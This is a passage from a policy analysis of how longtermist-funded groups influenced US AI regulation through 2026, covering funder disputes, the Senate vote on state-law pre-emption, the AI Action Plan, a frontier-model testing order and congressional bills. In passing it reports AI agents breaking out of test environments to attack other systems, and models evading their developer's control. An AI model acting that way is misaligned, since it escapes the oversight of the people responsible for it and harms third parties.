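The funders never published a full reply, but several corrected factual errors in a draft of his criticism. Some consult outside political experts before making grants, though he thought many of these advisers were too junior. One grant manager warned that public complaints would make it harder to recruit the experienced people he wanted. Open Philanthropy hired a governance specialist in April 2025, and Longview Philanthropy advertised for an AI policy expert that June.

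A funder could also have had good reasons to act as these did. Legal limits on lobbying push foundations' money toward research. The director took as his model the scoring system he had used for grants to homelessness services, where a funder can count the people housed. Teles and Schmitt argued that advocacy cannot be scored this way and that funders have to rely on trained judgment. After the model bill had gone a year without a congressional sponsor, a funder could reasonably have judged that its money would do more elsewhere.

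Whoever was right, the dispute suggests that the campaign for regulation was not centrally directed, because the movement's largest funder declined to support the group with the most far-reaching federal bill. The funder may have preferred less direct methods, such as paying for research and training future officials.

### A tally of the boldest requests

The table lists the requests to the federal government in the pause letter and the center's model bill, with duplicates merged. It omits the letter's call for institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, which is too vague to score. "In part" includes voluntary, informal and temporary versions of a request.

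| Request | Where it appeared | End of Biden's term | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or moratorium on training | Letter | No | No |
| Licenses for advanced models | Bill | No | In part: officials restrict some releases case by case |
| A regulator for AI | Both | In part: a testing institute without regulatory powers | In part: its successor |
| Tracking of powerful models and large clusters | Both | In part: Biden's reporting rules | No |
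| Labels for AI-generated content | Letter | In part: federal guidance | No |
| Outside audits | Letter | No | In part: companies' voluntary promise |
| Liability for harm | Both | No | No |
| Public money for safety research | Letter | In part: a small grant program | In part: recommended in the AI Action Plan |
| Power to halt a model in an emergency | Bill | No | In part: export controls used against Anthropic |

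Of the nine requests, the government had adopted four in part by the end of Biden's term and five in part by December 2026. It had adopted none in full by either date. The scoring is generous and a difference of one means little, but on these requests the movement did about as well under the next administration, whose officials disliked it, as it had under Biden's, whose officials it knew.

The list leaves out chip controls, DNA screening and government testing of models, on which the movement did better, so this is not a success rate for everything it wanted. Many other people also wanted audits, labels and liability, so crediting the movement even with a request that succeeded would require evidence that it changed the outcome.

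### The Senate's vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz rewrote the ban for the Senate as a condition on federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. If the ban had survived, California and New York would have had to risk federal funds to enforce the frontier AI laws they passed later that year.

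The margin overstates the opposition to the ban. The outcome depended on a few Republican votes. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed with Cruz to cut the ban to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, but she withdrew her support the day before the vote. Supporters of the ban then had little reason to be on the losing side, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

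A broad coalition opposed the ban. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had objected, as had 17 Republican governors, unions, child-safety groups and musicians. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, campaigned against it from the right. Encode, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, also campaigned against it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in The New York Times.

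Blackburn's change of mind ended the compromise, so her reasons matter most. She wanted to protect children online and to preserve a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Country music and child safety were causes in her state long before longtermists became interested in AI bills. Republican governors also had their own reason to defend state powers.

Safety groups helped organize opponents and brief their staff, which can matter when a few votes are in play. Without longtermist-funded organizations, the ban would probably still have failed, with a likelihood of roughly 75% to 90%. Its defeat was one of the most important federal decisions of 2025 for the movement because it kept the state bills viable, but other groups probably deserve most of the credit.

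### The 2025 AI Action Plan

Three weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies. Much of it conflicted with what safety groups wanted. It encouraged developers to release models that anyone can download, recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, and proposed no licensing requirements, liability rules or compute thresholds for developers. But several items closely matched earlier requests from the movement.

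| Item in the plan | Earlier request from the movement | Other likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Research on understanding and controlling AI systems | Safety researchers' work on interpretability and control | The Pentagon's research agency, which had funded work on explainable AI |
| Government tests for cyber and weapons risks | Safety groups and RAND | Biden's testing institute; agreements with companies |
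| Screening of DNA orders | Alstott's 2023 testimony | Federal guidance since 2010 |
| Exploring location checks on exported chips | A 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | A Senate Republican's bill of May 2025 |
| Tighter limits on chipmaking equipment | CSET's papers | Controls from Trump's first term |
| Secure data centers for military and intelligence work | RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights | The agencies' own needs |

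The research item is the most distinctive. It groups interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) with "control", a term safety researchers had recently adopted for methods of keeping an untrustworthy model from doing harm. An official worried only about China or cyberattacks would be less likely to pair them. The other items each have at least one strong alternative explanation.

Dean Ball, who wrote most of the plan, described the work in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview from soon after he left the White House. As the main drafter, he usually settled disagreements between agencies about wording. He sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, partly to prevent leaks and delay. The text was about three-quarters finished by late April 2025, and he spent the next two and a half months getting agencies to agree to it.

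The public sent more than 10,000 comments. Ball found a few of them extremely useful, including some on electricity for data centers. But he said he had done most of his research for the plan before joining the White House, which he considered a poor place to develop new ideas. He thought people had to arrive with their ideas "fully baked".

That is good evidence of influence through published research. If officials have no time to develop ideas, they depend on what they read before taking office, and longtermist donors had spent years funding such material. The research could therefore affect the plan without anyone lobbying Ball in 2025. But the same argument applies to every other author he had read, and in his account he does not credit any particular item to longtermist-funded work.

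Ball was not acting for the movement. He had publicly opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. In late 2024 he had also argued that a Trump administration might take AI safety more seriously than a Democratic one, and he told Statecraft that he still felt "great about that thesis". He thinks Republicans already care about values and human control in much the same way as safety researchers. If so, the match came partly from an outlook that the two groups had reached independently.

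Without longtermist-funded research, the plan would very probably still have covered testing and export controls (perhaps an 80% to 90% chance). Whether it would have included an item on interpretability and control is harder to judge (perhaps a 30% to 60% chance). The practical effect may also have been small, because the plan made recommendations that agencies could ignore. Ball stressed that its wording on location checks committed the government only to exploring them.

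### The June 2026 order on testing frontier models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of a new model, Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit software security flaws. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the announcement caused alarm in Washington and helped turn the White House toward safety measures it had opposed.

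Officials spent weeks negotiating an executive order on AI. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes a draft under which companies could voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies each wanted to test the models. The White House chief of staff publicly rebuked Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, for suggesting a system like the one for approving new drugs.

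On May 21 Trump called off the signing while executives were on their way to the ceremony. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, and said he did not want to lose the lead over China. David Sacks, who had left his post as the president's AI adviser in March, had phoned him that day. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that build AI models, made similar calls. Sacks had reportedly told officials earlier that week that he would not oppose the order. But according to a Politico report that Kahn cites, he told Trump that voluntary vetting would act as licensing in practice, and that a later administration could make it compulsory.

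Trump signed an order on June 2, twelve days after the canceled ceremony. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in three steps:

1. Security agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and set the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach it.
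2. A developer may ask the government whether a model qualifies, and may give it access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can fix their systems early.

The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, which addresses Sacks's first worry. It does little to protect against his second, because a later president could issue a different order and Congress could pass a law.

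The executives' influence is unusually easy to measure in this case because both a draft and a final text exist. If Kahn is right that the draft was voluntary, they delayed the order by twelve days and cut the maximum period of access by two-thirds. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the draft's 90-day testing as mandatory, in which case they won far more. Kahn is probably right, since Tech Policy Press called the two orders nearly identical and Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the draft as a voluntary system. Either way, three men with direct access to the president changed a federal policy within days. There is no evidence in the record that longtermist donors could have done the same in 2026.

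But that week the conservative group Humans First had organized a letter in which more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, asked him to test and approve powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favored government testing. The institute had an interest in that result, so the exact figure may be unreliable, but other polls also found that most Republicans were worried about AI.

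### From voluntary tests to outside auditors

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration finished the testing framework in August but did not disclose its contents. Over the summer, AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other systems, and employees of AI companies had warned publicly that worse incidents were coming.

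On September 29 Trump and six AI companies announced a further voluntary agreement, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work and told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

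The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31 and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Longtermist-funded organizations had failed to get outside assessment more often than any of their other requests, losing in Biden's order, the EU's AI Act and SB 53. This progress came under an administration whose officials blamed effective altruism for the demand for AI regulation.

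### Did hostile officials converge on their own?

As with the chip controls and DNA screening, support from hostile officials suggests that they came to the same view independently, in this case because of events. A model that can break into critical software is a security problem for any government, and AI agents that attack outside systems are a problem for anyone whose computers they reach.

The content of the June order supports this explanation, because an official who had never heard of effective altruism could have written it. Its tests cover only cyberattacks, a risk that security agencies understood long before longtermists took up AI. It does not mention biological weapons, loss of control or a compute threshold. It gave the central decision to the National Security Agency rather than the Commerce Department's testing center, which had closer ties to AI safety researchers.

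But officials' hostility rules out only influence that depends on their sympathy. They could still have relied on ideas, tests and institutions that longtermist money had helped to build.

The strongest example is testing models for dangerous abilities before their release. In 2022 and 2023, few people outside the AI companies and a handful of safety groups worked on such tests. METR, a longtermist-funded evaluation group, was among the first to try them on frontier models. By 2026, AI companies and government institutes in Washington and London ran these tests routinely, so Trump's officials could ask for access to models without first persuading anyone that testing was possible. The government had its own expertise on cyberattacks, though, as the Pentagon's research agency had been running contests for automated hacking systems since the 2010s.

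Longtermist funders may also have influenced policy through Anthropic, in which Moskovitz invested early and which was founded partly out of concern about catastrophic risk. A less worried developer might have released Mythos widely without a warning, and the government would then have learned about its abilities from attacks. But Kahn reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and by Britain's AI Security Institute. Another company would therefore have presented the government with the same problem within months.

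Without longtermist-funded organizations, but assuming Anthropic still existed, the chance of a testing order like this one by the end of 2026 was perhaps 75% to 90%. If the longtermist movement is responsible for Anthropic's caution, the chance was somewhat lower, or the order would have come a few months later and after more damage.

The September agreement is harder to attribute. Safety groups had asked for outside audits for years, and the task force's interest in models that escape control is much closer to the movement's distinctive worry than a test of hacking ability is. But American law has long required internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight for company accounts, and an administration that wanted a familiar way to supervise six large companies could easily have borrowed the idea from there.

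### Bills before Congress in late 2026

In September, Senator Ted Cruz, who had investigated the movement's funders two years earlier, was negotiating an AI safety bill with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites sources who said that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motive. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

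The most developed House bill was the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It grew out of a 269-page draft that would have frozen state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July version, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed verifiers and allow the Commerce Department to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

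The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's SB 53. Both set the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Both also cover a model that evades its developer's control, or that acts without human oversight in ways that would amount to "murder, assault, extortion, or theft". Two drafters are unlikely to have chosen that list independently, so the bill probably took its wording from SB 53, which Encode co-sponsored. The July version would also have stopped states from imposing new duties of the same kind, including those in SB 53. ARI welcomed the bill as an improvement on the June draft but wanted "critical changes" (ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

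In October, a bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked to Politico, and former allies of the company opposed it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that evaluators could certify themselves and that the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a model. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the bill made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic promised revisions. This sharp disagreement is hard to reconcile with some critics' view that the company and the safety groups are one lobby.

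*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three stronger proposals under consideration by early December. None of them would override stricter state laws.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | Independent verification; the government can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Approval required before a company releases an advanced model |
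| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies; binding standards; liability; limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Two ideas that failed in 2023 have returned. Schiff's bill would create a licensing system, though Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit the growth of a model's capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Of these proposals, it comes closest to the pause. Its sponsors include one Republican, Maloy. Most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.
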